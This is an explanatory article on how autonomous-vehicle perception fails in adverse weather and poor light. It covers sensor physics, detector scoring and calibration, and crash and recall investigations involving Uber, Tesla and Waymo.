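# How vehicle perception fails in bad weather and poor visibility: sensor failure, scarce data and the evidence needed before deployment

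## What does a vehicle's perception system do, and how can it fail?

A vehicle's perception system uses sensors and software to identify the objects, road surfaces and free space around the vehicle. Self-driving taxis depend on it entirely, and many ordinary cars use a simpler one to brake for pedestrians or stay in their lane. The usual sensors are cameras, radar and, on many self-driving cars, lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples, then find the road users in the sensor data. Fog, rain, snow, glare, darkness and dust, together called *adverse conditions*, degrade what the sensors receive. The networks have also usually learned from far fewer examples of these conditions than of clear days.

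### From the road to the brakes

A car travelling at 50 km/h on a foggy road covers about 14 metres a second, so it will reach a pedestrian who steps out 60 metres ahead in a little over four seconds.

Light from the pedestrian's coat passes through the fog to the camera, which records colour and shape. The lidar sends out laser pulses, and a pulse that hits her comes back after 0.4 millionths of a second. The sensor calculates her distance from that delay and builds a cloud of 3D points from many such pulses. Radar does much the same with radio waves about 4 millimetres long, and it also measures her speed from the change in frequency of the returning wave. Beigi and Park (2025) compare the three sensors in *Impact of Critical Situations on Autonomous Vehicles and Strategies for Improvement*. Cameras are best at detecting colour and lane markings, and lidar is best at measuring exact position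 and shape. Radar works well in bad weather, but its resolution is too coarse to tell many kinds of object apart.

The sensor data goes to the detector, a neural network that outputs objects, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. *Sensor fusion* combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate, and it can happen before, inside or after the detector. A tracker then links detections over time to estimate each object's direction and speed. Other software predicts where the object will go, and a planner decides whether to brake.

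On a dry road, firm braking at 7 metres per second squared stops the car in about 14 metres. If the detector finds the pedestrian at 60 metres, the rest of the chain has about three seconds to start braking. If fog delays detection until she is 20 metres away, it has less than half a second.

Developers draw the boundaries between these stages in different places. In the system described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time to produce a list of objects. Another part predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, and a separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. A developer can also train a single network to go straight from pixels to steering commands. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, rejects that approach in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026)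 because, it says, people cannot easily find out how such a network reaches its decisions. Waymo is defending its own design, but without an intermediate list of objects, it is hard for crash investigators to tell whether the network missed a pedestrian or detected one and drove towards them anyway.

### How engineers train and score a detector

Engineers train a detector on *labelled data*, recordings in which people or software have marked the objects the network should learn to find. The network predicts which objects are in each recording, and a training program measures how far the predictions are from the labels and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the difference. The program repeats this many times. The network learns what a pedestrian looks like in fog only from these recordings, so if they contain hardly any fog, it has to rely on what it learned in clear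 air.

The confidence score is a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 can only be read as an 80 percent chance that the object is real if someone has checked the scores against how often such detections are right. The software keeps detections above a chosen threshold and discards the rest.

Researchers score the result by comparing the remaining detections with the labels. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors, uses the common rule that a detection is correct if the area its box shares with the labelled box is at least half the area the two cover together. A second box on the same pedestrian is a false alarm, and a pedestrian without a matching box is a miss.

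Suppose the recordings show 100 pedestrians, and the detector finds 80 of them and raises 10 false alarms. Its *recall*, the share of real objects that it finds, is 80 out of 100. Its *precision*, the share of its detections that are real, is 80 out of 90. Moving the threshold changes both, as these invented figures show:

| Confidence threshold | Pedestrians found, of 100 | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
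|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60 | 2 | 60% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 80% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 60 | 90% | 60% |

A detector that scores badly at one threshold may do well at another, so researchers usually report a figure that covers them all. They plot precision against recall as the threshold falls and take the area under the curve, the *average precision*:

AP = ∫ P(R) dR, with recall R running from 0 to 1.

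The standard detection score is the *mean average precision* (mAP), which is the mean of the average precision over all classes of object. Its details vary between data sets. *nuScenes* (2019), recorded in Boston and Singapore, matches detections to real objects by the distance between their centres on the ground and leaves out the parts of the precision-recall curve where either value is below 10 percent. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that nuScenes uses centre distance because lidar often returns too few points from an object to show its exact extent. The nuScenes score averages the results for ten classes at four matching thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. An mAP from nuScenes is therefore not comparable with one from a data set that matches by overlap.

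mAP has two weaknesses as a measure of safety. It averages over every threshold, while a car on the road uses only the one its engineers picked, and it counts a missed pedestrian 10 metres ahead the same as one far down the road. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) tested a score that accounts for speed and for which objects matter for safety. The score mostly followed the same trend as mAP, but one widely used detector did much worse on it than on mAP. In a rural scene with only two objects, all the detectors did much better on the safety score than on mAP, because the object they tended to miss was too far away to matter.

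*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) looks for a threshold at which the detector misses no pedestrian in the foreground of the validation data, the recordings engineers use to check and tune the detector. Such a threshold may not exist, and if it does, the guarantee covers only those recordings.

### When the road differs from the training data

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. Fog, a new city or a different camera can cause one. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one set of street images, set its thresholds on similar images and tested it on a different set. Most of its errors were missed objects. In a second experiment, by Kuzucu and colleagues, adjusting the confidence scores made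 them more trustworthy on images with added fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Neither method guarantees a miss rate under the new conditions, because both set the thresholds on data similar to the training data.

An *edge case* is a rare object or situation that a system must handle even though it hardly appears in the training data. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire, where turning round may be the right choice even if the lane past it is clear. A pedestrian in fog, by contrast, is a common object under a distribution shift. An edge case and a distribution shift can also occur together, as when a lorry lies on its side in a snowstorm.

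Developers limit their exposure to both by fixing an *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, weather, light and speeds in which they intend a system to operate. Uber's self-driving test cars in Tempe, Arizona, had such a domain in 2018, when one of the cars killed a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the cars could drive themselves on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software enforced the limits of the map, but the human operator in the driver's seat had to judge whether the rain was too heavy.

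### Who has to act when perception fails

The answer depends on the kind of system, and product names can be misleading. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual classification, from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the technology is *driver assistance*. A Level 2 system steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and take over when needed, whether or not the car gives a warning. The SAE (2021) chart reads, "You must constantly supervise these support features". From Level 3, the technology is an *automated driving system*, which drives without a human watching, within its operational design domain. A Level 3 system may prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over, so it must detect in time that it needs help. At Levels 4 and 5, the system cannot rely on anyone taking over and must slow down or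 stop by itself.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system, relies on cameras alone, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an investigation summary from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. If the cameras fail in glare, the driver must step in. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about nine crashes, says the drivers may not have known that the conditions were causing the system to fail, or that they were responsible for intervening.

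The Uber car had an automated driving system still under development, with a human operator as the backup. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation, which makes a human operator a weaker safeguard than one might expect.

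### Five places where the chain can break

The signal can weaken before it reaches the sensor. Fog droplets scatter both the light travelling from the pedestrian to the camera and the lidar's pulses, so the data can be poor even when every sensor is working properly.

A *sensor fault* is a problem with the sensor itself, such as mud on a lens, a lidar knocked out of alignment by a minor bump, lost data or a dead unit. Rain can act both outside the sensor and on it, because drops in the air weaken the signal and drops on the lens block it. For its Tesla investigation, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. This definition can exclude ordinary rain, which the wipers remove, and darkness, which the headlights light up.

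Even with a usable signal and working sensors, the network can misread the data, as it did in the Tempe crash, which the NTSB reconstructed second by second. The car was travelling at 44 mph at night, on a dry road with street lighting, when a woman crossed pushing a bicycle. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but she appears in the camera video only about 2 seconds before. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and at 2.6 seconds briefly classified her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each change of class also erased her tracking history, without which the software treated her as stationary. Whenever a class lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane,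 as a car would.

The system may also fail to register how poor its data has become. *Degradation detection* is software that detects when sensing has become too poor and triggers a warning, a lower speed or a stop. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either did not detect conditions such as glare and dust or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. General AI models do poorly on a related task. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that interpret images with multiple-choice questions about camera, lidar and radar data from real drives, many of them in rain, snow or fog. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right cautious action 99.8 percent of the time, but correctly judged how well a given sensor could pick up a given object only 54.5 percent of the time. A model that always chose the cautious option would presumably do well on the questions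 about actions.

Finally, the system can perceive the hazard and respond wrongly. In Tempe the software recognised that the woman was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact but held back the brakes for one second, and the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had programmed that delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. It had also ruled out emergency braking when that could only make a crash less severe. Even without the delay, the software could not have prevented the crash, because it limited how quickly braking could increase, and full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up.

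In a more recent case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came upon a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be impassable but carried on at reduced speed, so the failure was not one of classification. The cause is often less clear, as in another Waymo recall, which concerns cars that could drive at speed into motorway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

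The Tempe car's driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and inspectors found no mechanical defect that could have played a part. The system worked as designed, but the design was not good enough for a person crossing mid-block at night. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with its factory-fitted emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, but the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real figure might be lower.

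Safety standards treat a broken component and an inadequate design as separate problems, and the two need different fixes. A self-test can detect a dead lidar, and a mechanic can replace it. A system with an inadequate design passes its self-tests, and the weakness appears only in conditions the system cannot handle. Its developers then have to improve the design or narrow the operational design domain. Waymo narrowed the domain on the day of the flood, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high, while it worked on a permanent fix.

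## What do fog, rain, snow, glare and darkness do to each sensor?

Fog that hides a car from cameras and lidar may barely weaken its radar echo, because radar waves are thousands of times longer than light waves. Visible light has a wavelength of about 0.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), most automotive lidars use infrared light of about 0.9 micrometres, and radar uses 4-millimetre waves. Fog droplets are typically a few micrometres across, which is large enough to scatter light strongly but far too small to disturb radar waves much.

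### Cameras in fog and rain

A camera can show a pedestrian only if her coat differs in brightness from what is behind her. Fog reduces this contrast in two ways. The droplets scatter some of the light from the coat out of the camera's line of sight, and they scatter daylight from all around into it. A dark coat looks paler with every metre of distance until it matches the fog behind it. In uniform fog, the contrast C at distance d follows an exponential law:

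C(d) = C0 · exp(−βd)

C0 is the contrast close up, and β, the extinction coefficient, measures how quickly the fog removes light from a beam. Each extra metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining contrast.

Meteorologists describe fog by its *visibility*, or meteorological optical range. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) gives the official definition as the distance over which the air reduces a beam of lamplight to 5 percent of its original strength. *FogDrive* (2026), a data set of simulated fog, applies the same 5 percent threshold to contrast. Setting exp(−βV) to 0.05 gives a visibility V of about 3/β.

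At a visibility of 50 metres, β is therefore 0.06 per metre. The pedestrian keeps 30 percent of her contrast at 20 metres and 5 percent at 50 metres. At 60 metres, where the car in the earlier example had three seconds to spare, she keeps less than 3 percent.

Raindrops are hundreds of times wider than fog droplets, so the same amount of water forms far fewer drops and blocks much less light. Rain therefore usually reduces the contrast of camera images less than fog does. Drops on the glass can blur an image more than drops in the air. Smith and colleagues, from the UK's National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office, measured this at an outdoor site where cameras, lidars and radars faced fixed targets up to 250 metres away for two years. On 20 October 2022, rain peaked at 112 mm per hour around dawn, and the camera recorded less fine detail as visibility fell below about 1,000 metres. Later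 that day, rain of less than 7 mm per hour sometimes blurred the image more than the downpour did, because drops had settled on the camera's window. The heaviest rain fell before sunrise, so poor light also affected those images.

### Glare and darkness

A camera pixel collects light during each exposure until it is *saturated*, after which it records the same white however bright the scene is. According to *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026), the brightest part of a real scene can be 100,000,000 times as bright as the darkest, while a standard 8-bit image covers a ratio of 256 to 1. When a car drives out of a tunnel into low sun, an exposure long enough to show the tunnel walls turns the exit white and hides anyone standing in it, while a shorter exposure keeps the detail outside but turns the walls black.

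Cameras can merge several exposures to capture a wide range of brightness, but a moving car is in a different place in each one and leaves ghost outlines. Some sensors therefore capture the full range in one shot. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) compared two such designs on simulated daytime tunnels and night roads. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested another approach, in which a pixel that reaches its maximum value resets to zero and keeps counting. Under extreme saturation, a standard detector did better on these images than on ordinary ones, without retraining.

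The sun or a headlight also affects parts of the image away from the light. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) attributes *veiling glare* to stray light that scatters off imperfect lens surfaces and coatings. This glare covers the image in a pale haze and lowers contrast, much as fog does. Lens flare adds bright shapes to the image and can be caused by fine scratches from everyday use. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of emergency vehicle lights, notes that earlier research mostly measured how flare affects image quality and rarely measured how many objects a detector misses as a result.

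In darkness the problem is too few photons, the particles of light. They arrive at random, so a pixel that should receive N photons typically receives about √N more or fewer. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore at best

SNR = N / √N = √N.

With 10,000 photons the random error is 1 percent, and with 100 it is 10 percent. Halving the error takes four times as much light. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 centimetres in a hundredth of a second. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) calculated this trade-off for a sensor with no electronic noise. At 50 lux, typical of a living room, photon noise or motion blur would severely degrade almost every image. The blur came from head movements, so the result does not apply directly to cars. However, the photon limit applies to any camera, and street lighting is usually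 dimmer than 50 lux.

Software can brighten a dark image, but it brightens the noise too. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that processing cannot recreate what the sensor did not record. It also warns against treating low light as a single problem, because the sensor needs to collect more light on a dim, evenly lit road but capture a wider range of brightness at a tunnel exit. For finding pedestrians at night, *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) concludes that adding an infrared camera or lidar can work better than enhancing the image.

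### Why fog costs lidar more than it costs a camera

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness does it no harm, though a low sun close to the target can add noise. The laser light has to cross the fog twice, however. The power P that returns from an object at distance R follows the relation

P(R) ∝ ρ · exp(−2βR) / R²

where ρ is the share of light that the object reflects. The 2 accounts for the trip out and back. The R² appears because the object scatters the light in many directions, and the share that reaches the sensor shrinks with the square of the distance.

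When visibility is 50 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 5 percent (exp(−3)) of its contrast in the camera image. Its lidar return falls to about 0.25 percent (exp(−6)) of the clear-air value, which is as weak as the return from the same object about a kilometre away in clear air.

The example assumes that fog weakens the laser as much as it weakens visible light, which is reasonable in dense fog. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, cite a laboratory study in which the loss of light did not depend on wavelength between 0.6 and 1.5 micrometres when visibility was below 500 metres.

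Bijelic and colleagues, then at Daimler, tested four lidars in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France. A person moved panels half a metre square through the fog while the researchers recorded the farthest distance at which each lidar detected them. When visibility was below 40 metres, the lidars stopped detecting even a panel that reflected 90 percent of the light before it was 25 metres away.

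The equation gives a similar result. In clear air, one of the lidars could detect objects with 80 percent reflectivity at up to 120 metres and objects with 10 percent reflectivity at up to 50 metres. At a visibility of 40 metres, those ranges fall to about 22 and 16 metres. A pedestrian in dark clothes is closer to the 10 percent case, and braking alone takes a car 14 metres at 50 km/h.

More laser power would extend the range, but eye-safety rules limit that power. The lidars in the chamber ran below full power, and Bijelic and colleagues suspect that strong echoes from nearby droplets led the automatic control to turn the laser down. Using several echoes per pulse and adjusting the noise threshold added only a few metres of range.

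These lidars are now old, but recent work still finds large losses. Most lidars keep only the peaks of the returning light. *Fog-FWL* (2026) recorded the whole signal over time in 7,527 scans in artificial fog and found that peak detection discards most returns from objects when the fog is dense. Software may therefore be able to recover some of the lost range, but *Fog-FWL* has not yet reported whether this helps a detector.

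In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) measured fog density from a car on a closed track, using the fog's own echoes. The echoes weakened over the first three metres at a rate that gave a β of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, or a visibility of about 14 metres. Lee reports 17 to 19 metres for the same fog because he calculates it as 3.9/β, which corresponds to a 2 percent threshold. Fog limits from different studies are comparable only if they use the same threshold.

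Results in natural fog were less clear-cut. On one foggy morning at the British site, the returns from highly reflective lidar targets grew stronger as visibility rose to about 750 metres, then levelled off. But the number of points on a target was higher in the fog than after it cleared, possibly because the wet surface scattered more light back, so a high point count does not prove that the lidar is working well.

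Studies disagree about how much rain affects lidar. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives a loss of about 35 decibels per kilometre for a 0.9-micrometre lidar in rain of 25 mm per hour. Each 10 decibels is a tenfold loss of power, so an object 50 metres away would still return almost half its clear-air signal over the 100-metre round trip. Fog with 50 metres visibility causes a loss of about 260 decibels per kilometre. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites experiments in which rain of 45 mm per hour cut the distance at which lidar recognised objects by about 30 percent, and *Adaptive Sensor Fusion for Robust Perception in Dense Fog* cites others that found a loss of up to half. *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* (2025) cites work in which even heavy rain made little difference. The results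 probably differ partly because the studies used different targets. A pale car at 30 metres can lose half its signal and still be easy to detect, but the same loss would hide a dark object near the limit of the lidar's range.

### False returns from droplets and snowflakes

Droplets and snowflakes also reflect light back to the sensor. If the echo from a nearby droplet is stronger than the echo from the car behind it, a lidar that keeps only one return per pulse records the droplet instead of the car. Gupta and colleagues found that rain and snow produce scattered false points that thin out with distance. Dense fog, dust and fine mist often produce a "wall" of points near the sensor or at the edge of the cloud. Spray behind a lorry and condensed exhaust on a cold morning can produce similar clusters on the road ahead.

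ROADVIEW, a four-year European project, studied how to remove such points. Its partners fitted cars with lidar, radar and cameras, modelled how weather adds noise to each sensor, and recorded data in several kinds of bad weather. Aksoy (2025), the project's coordinator, showed wet, sticky snow clogging the sensors within 8.5 seconds.

To make *REHEARSE-3D*, one of the project's data sets, Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues (2025) used sprinklers to produce rain of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour on an outdoor track. Software labelled 9.2 billion lidar and radar points, counting as rain any point above the road that did not belong to a known object. Sprinklers do not fully reproduce a storm. The heaviest rain covered only 28 metres of the track, so a laser pulse aimed at a target further away travelled partly through dry air. Wind made rainfall at the lightest setting vary between 8 and 14 mm per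 hour over the first 80 metres.

ROADVIEW presented its final results in August 2026 at a test hall in Germany that can produce rain of 120 mm per hour and fog with about 7 metres visibility. According to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*, removing false lidar points improved semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every point, by about 5 percent and object detection by no more than 2 percent. This suggests that false points cause only a small part of the drop in detection performance in bad weather.

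Measurements in real snow support this. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, ran five lidar detectors on recordings from Michigan and Canada. In the Michigan recordings, snowflakes made up an average of 9 percent of the points in a scan, with a range of 0.7 to 28 percent. Filtering them out raised average precision by 6.7 percent on those recordings but made almost no difference on the Canadian ones, which contained less snow and came from a lidar with half as many laser channels.

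Yang and Bos also found that the detectors did better as snowfall grew heavier, even after filtering. The cars in the snowiest scans returned more lidar points, which made them easier to find. Yang and Bos suggest that settled snow makes cars larger and their shiny paint less mirror-like, so more light returns to the sensor, but they have not tested this. A comparison of light and heavy snow can therefore mislead unless it accounts for each car's distance and number of lidar points.

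Filtering can also shorten a lidar's range. Gupta and colleagues tested filters that remove isolated points. The better ones, which allow for the wider gaps between points at long range, had precision and recall above 90 percent in real snow and simulated dense fog. However, they removed sparse distant points, which cut the lidar's range by about 60 percent in the fog and about 3 percent in the snow.

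### What radar gains and lacks

Fog droplets are about a thousand times smaller than a radar's wavelength, so they scatter very little of the signal. They also absorb some of it, roughly in proportion to the weight of water in the air, but fog holds little water. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) modelled radar and lidar over 200 metres and found that fog weakened the lidar signal considerably but left radar largely unaffected.

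Raindrops are about half a millimetre to 6 millimetres across, close to the length of a radar wave, so they scatter it much more. In rain of 25 mm per hour, radar loses about 10 decibels per kilometre, less than a third of the lidar figure in decibels. It would still receive about 80 percent of the echo from an object 50 metres away. Snow contains ice, which affects radar less than liquid water does, and *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* puts the loss at about 6 decibels per kilometre in snowfall of 10 mm per hour.

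At the British site, the echo from a radar target 175 metres away weakened by about 0.16 decibels for each millimetre of rain per hour. At 25 mm per hour the loss was 4 decibels, close to the 3.5 expected from the general figure for a 350-metre round trip. In the downpour of 20 October, the echo fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal strength, and nearly vanished. Some hail also fell, which the rain model did not include. If the whole loss had come from the air, a target 50 metres away would have lost about 6 decibels and kept a quarter of its echo.

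Fog affected this radar more than would be expected from droplets in the air alone. On the morning of 18 March 2022, visibility stayed low and fairly steady, but the radar echoes grew weaker hour by hour. Smith and colleagues attribute the weakening to water collecting on the sensor and the targets. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports that a film of water on the sensor can bend the radar beam, while a layer of ice has no effect.

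Rain creates false radar echoes too. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), a radar detected raindrops up to about 5 metres away in light rain and 11 metres away in heavy rain. It also received the fewest points from the target in heavy rain. The paper still describes radar as generally robust.

The long waves that get through fog also make radar images coarse. The width of a radar beam in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With a 10-centimetre antenna, the beam is about 2 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres, so the echoes from a pedestrian and a parked car beside them can merge into one. At the same distance, the lidars in the snow recordings took a measurement about every 15 to 17 centimetres.

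Newer *4D radar* measures height as well as distance, direction and speed, but *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still lists sparse points and limited height accuracy among its weaknesses. Poor height accuracy makes it hard to distinguish a stationary car from a bridge over the road. Radar measures only how fast an object moves towards or away from it, so it detects almost none of a pedestrian's own speed when she crosses directly in front of the car. *Multipath*, in which the waves also bounce off a barrier or the road, can make an object appear where there is none. Unwanted echoes (*clutter*) and signals from other radars can also create false objects or hide real ones.

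Radar can still be far more useful than a camera when the weather is bad enough. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) compared AI models that describe a road scene from either camera or radar data, using F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. The camera model scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, while the radar models stayed above 0.44 in all conditions, though 0.44 is a modest score. The training data contained none of the fog or light-snow recordings, so the camera model's low scores partly reflect the difference between its training and test data.

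Tests in simulated weather often degrade radar data less than real weather would. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) found large gains from replacing lidar with radar in simulated fog and rain, but they degraded only the lidar and camera data because no validated model of radar's losses was available. Their results therefore cannot show how much radar would help in a downpour like the one in October 2022.

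### Thermal, gated and short-wave infrared cameras

A thermal camera detects the infrared radiation that warm objects emit. It works in complete darkness, and headlights do not dazzle it. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* lists pedestrians, animals and other vehicles among the objects it detects well. But it cannot record colour, and a person shows up poorly against a background of similar temperature.

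A *gated camera* sends out a pulse of light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. Light from 50 metres away takes a third of a microsecond to return, while light scattered by fog 5 metres away takes a tenth of that time and arrives before the shutter opens. This removes much of the haze, but fog still weakens the pulse on the way out and back, as it does a lidar's. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* compared gated and standard cameras in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber at visibilities between 10 and 60 metres. Bijelic and colleagues summarize the result as better performance in bad weather, but less accurate distances.

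Short-wave infrared cameras use light of roughly 1 to 2.5 micrometres. They can help in haze, whose particles are smaller than those of fog. The laboratory study that Bijelic and colleagues cite gives little reason to expect wavelengths up to 1.5 micrometres to help in dense fog. Short-wave infrared detectors also cost more than ordinary camera chips.

The main effects on the three standard sensors are:

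| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, 50 m visibility | Keeps 5% of contrast at 50 m | Keeps about 0.25% of the return at 50 m; false points form a wall | Little loss in the air; water on surfaces weakens echoes |
| Heavy rain | Some loss of contrast; drops on the glass blur the image | Studies range from little effect to half the range lost; scattered false points | About 10 dB per km at 25 mm/h; false echoes close to the car |
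| Falling snow | Lower contrast; flakes hide objects | Flakes made up 0.7–28% of points in one data set | About 6 dB per km at 10 mm/h |
| Spray, dust and exhaust | Hide objects behind the cloud | Dense clusters of false points | Spray can cause false echoes; dust has little effect |
| Low sun or headlights | Saturation, flare and veiling glare | Low sun can add noise | No effect |
| Darkness | Noise or motion blur | No loss | No loss |

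## Why does a poor image or scan become a missed object?

In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 30 percent of her contrast, so the camera image still shows her. Whether the detector reports her depends on the confidence score its neural network assigns at that lower contrast.

### From weak features to low scores

An image network has many layers of small filters. A filter in the first layer multiplies each patch of pixels by learned weights and adds up the results. One filter might give a large number wherever a dark area meets a light one, such as at the edge of a coat. Later layers combine edges into *features*, which are larger patterns such as a leg or a head above shoulders, and the last layers turn the features into scores.

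If fog cuts the contrast at the edge of a person's coat to 30 percent of its clear-weather value, the output of the edge filter also falls to about 30 percent. Later layers can make the loss worse, because many networks set every output below a certain level to zero, and an edge that is too weak does not reach the next layer. Networks learn these levels in training, mostly from clear images.

Detectors commonly calculate the score s from a single number z, which adds up the evidence for an object:

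s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose z is 2 for the pedestrian in clear air, which gives her a score of 0.88. If weaker features lower z to −1, the score drops to 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the software discards the detection, so the planner doesn't receive it.

Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) measured this kind of failure in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*. They trained a common detector, YOLOv5m, to find drones in clear videos, then added artificial fog to the test videos at ten densities. Recall fell from 92 percent in clear air to 38 percent at the third-lightest density. The remaining detections were still accurate, with boxes that overlapped the true ones by about 75 percent on average at every density. About 70 percent of the total loss in mAP had occurred by the third density, so a test that compared only clear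 air with thick fog would not have shown how early the decline began. The exact figures do not apply to roads, because a small drone against the sky has little contrast to lose and the artificial fog was added without accounting for real distances.

On a road, detectors usually miss distant objects first because fog removes more of their contrast and they cover fewer pixels. An object of height H at distance d is f · H / d pixels tall, where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels. If f is 1,000, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall covers 85 pixels at 20 metres and 28 at 60 metres. In a network whose finest grid has one cell for every 8 pixels, the pedestrian spans about 11 cells at 20 metres but only 3 or 4 at 60, so the network has much less evidence to combine. In simulated street scenes, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that distant pedestrians received lower scores than near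 ones and that denser fog lowered their scores further. In the drone videos, fog did not reduce detection of small targets more than large ones, but the fog there was no thicker in front of a distant drone than in front of a near one.

Lidar detectors identify objects from the arrangement of points, and bad weather removes some of these points and adds false ones. Even in clear air, the number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, so a pedestrian with 90 points at 20 metres has about 10 at 60 metres. If fog removes half of those, the detector has to recognise a person from about five points.

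Degraded data can also make a detector report objects that are not there, because haze or noise sometimes resembles a pattern it has learned. *HazyDet* (2024), which presents a data set of hazy scenes filmed from drones, shows false alarms where fog had distorted the features. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. At night, one of the five, Faster R-CNN, fell from 48 to 18 percent precision for cars, so more than four in five of the cars it reported were false alarms.

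Engineers can lower the threshold to recover weak detections, but this may cause too many false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a detector missed 20 percent of objects on clear days and 28 to 36 percent at night with the same threshold. Bringing the night figure back to 20 percent required thresholds so low that the detector raised 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Between 11 and 18 percent of the objects never received a score above 0.001, so no practical threshold would have recovered them.

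### Why high confidence can be wrong

A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right. Researchers check this by sorting detections into groups with similar scores and comparing the average score in each group with the share of detections that are correct. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

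Here n_m is the number of detections in group m, and N is the total number of detections. Suppose 60 detections have an average score of 0.9, but only 45 of them, or 75 percent, are real. Another 40 have an average score of 0.6, and 24 of them, or 60 percent, are real. The gap between average score and the fraction that are real is 0.15 in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is (60/100) × 0.15 = 0.09.

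Training fits the network's scores to the labels in the training data only. The network learns, for example, that a certain combination of features was labeled "car" 95 percent of the time in those recordings. In snow, a snowdrift or a smear on the image may produce the same combination, and the network will then give it the same score. The formula for s returns a number between 0 and 1 for any input, without checking how unfamiliar the input is. A score of 0.95 therefore reflects how often that combination was a car in the training data, and someone has to test whether it is a car equally often in snow.

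In such a test by Mahin and colleagues, the ECE of Faster R-CNN rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain, and that of DETR, another detector, rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. The three YOLO detectors stayed at or below about 0.02 in all conditions. Mahin and colleagues interpret this as reliable confidence, which is too generous because the ECE covers only the boxes a detector outputs, not the pedestrians it misses completely. The ECE of YOLO11m was even slightly lower at night than by day, although its recall for pedestrians had dropped from 55 to 36 percent.

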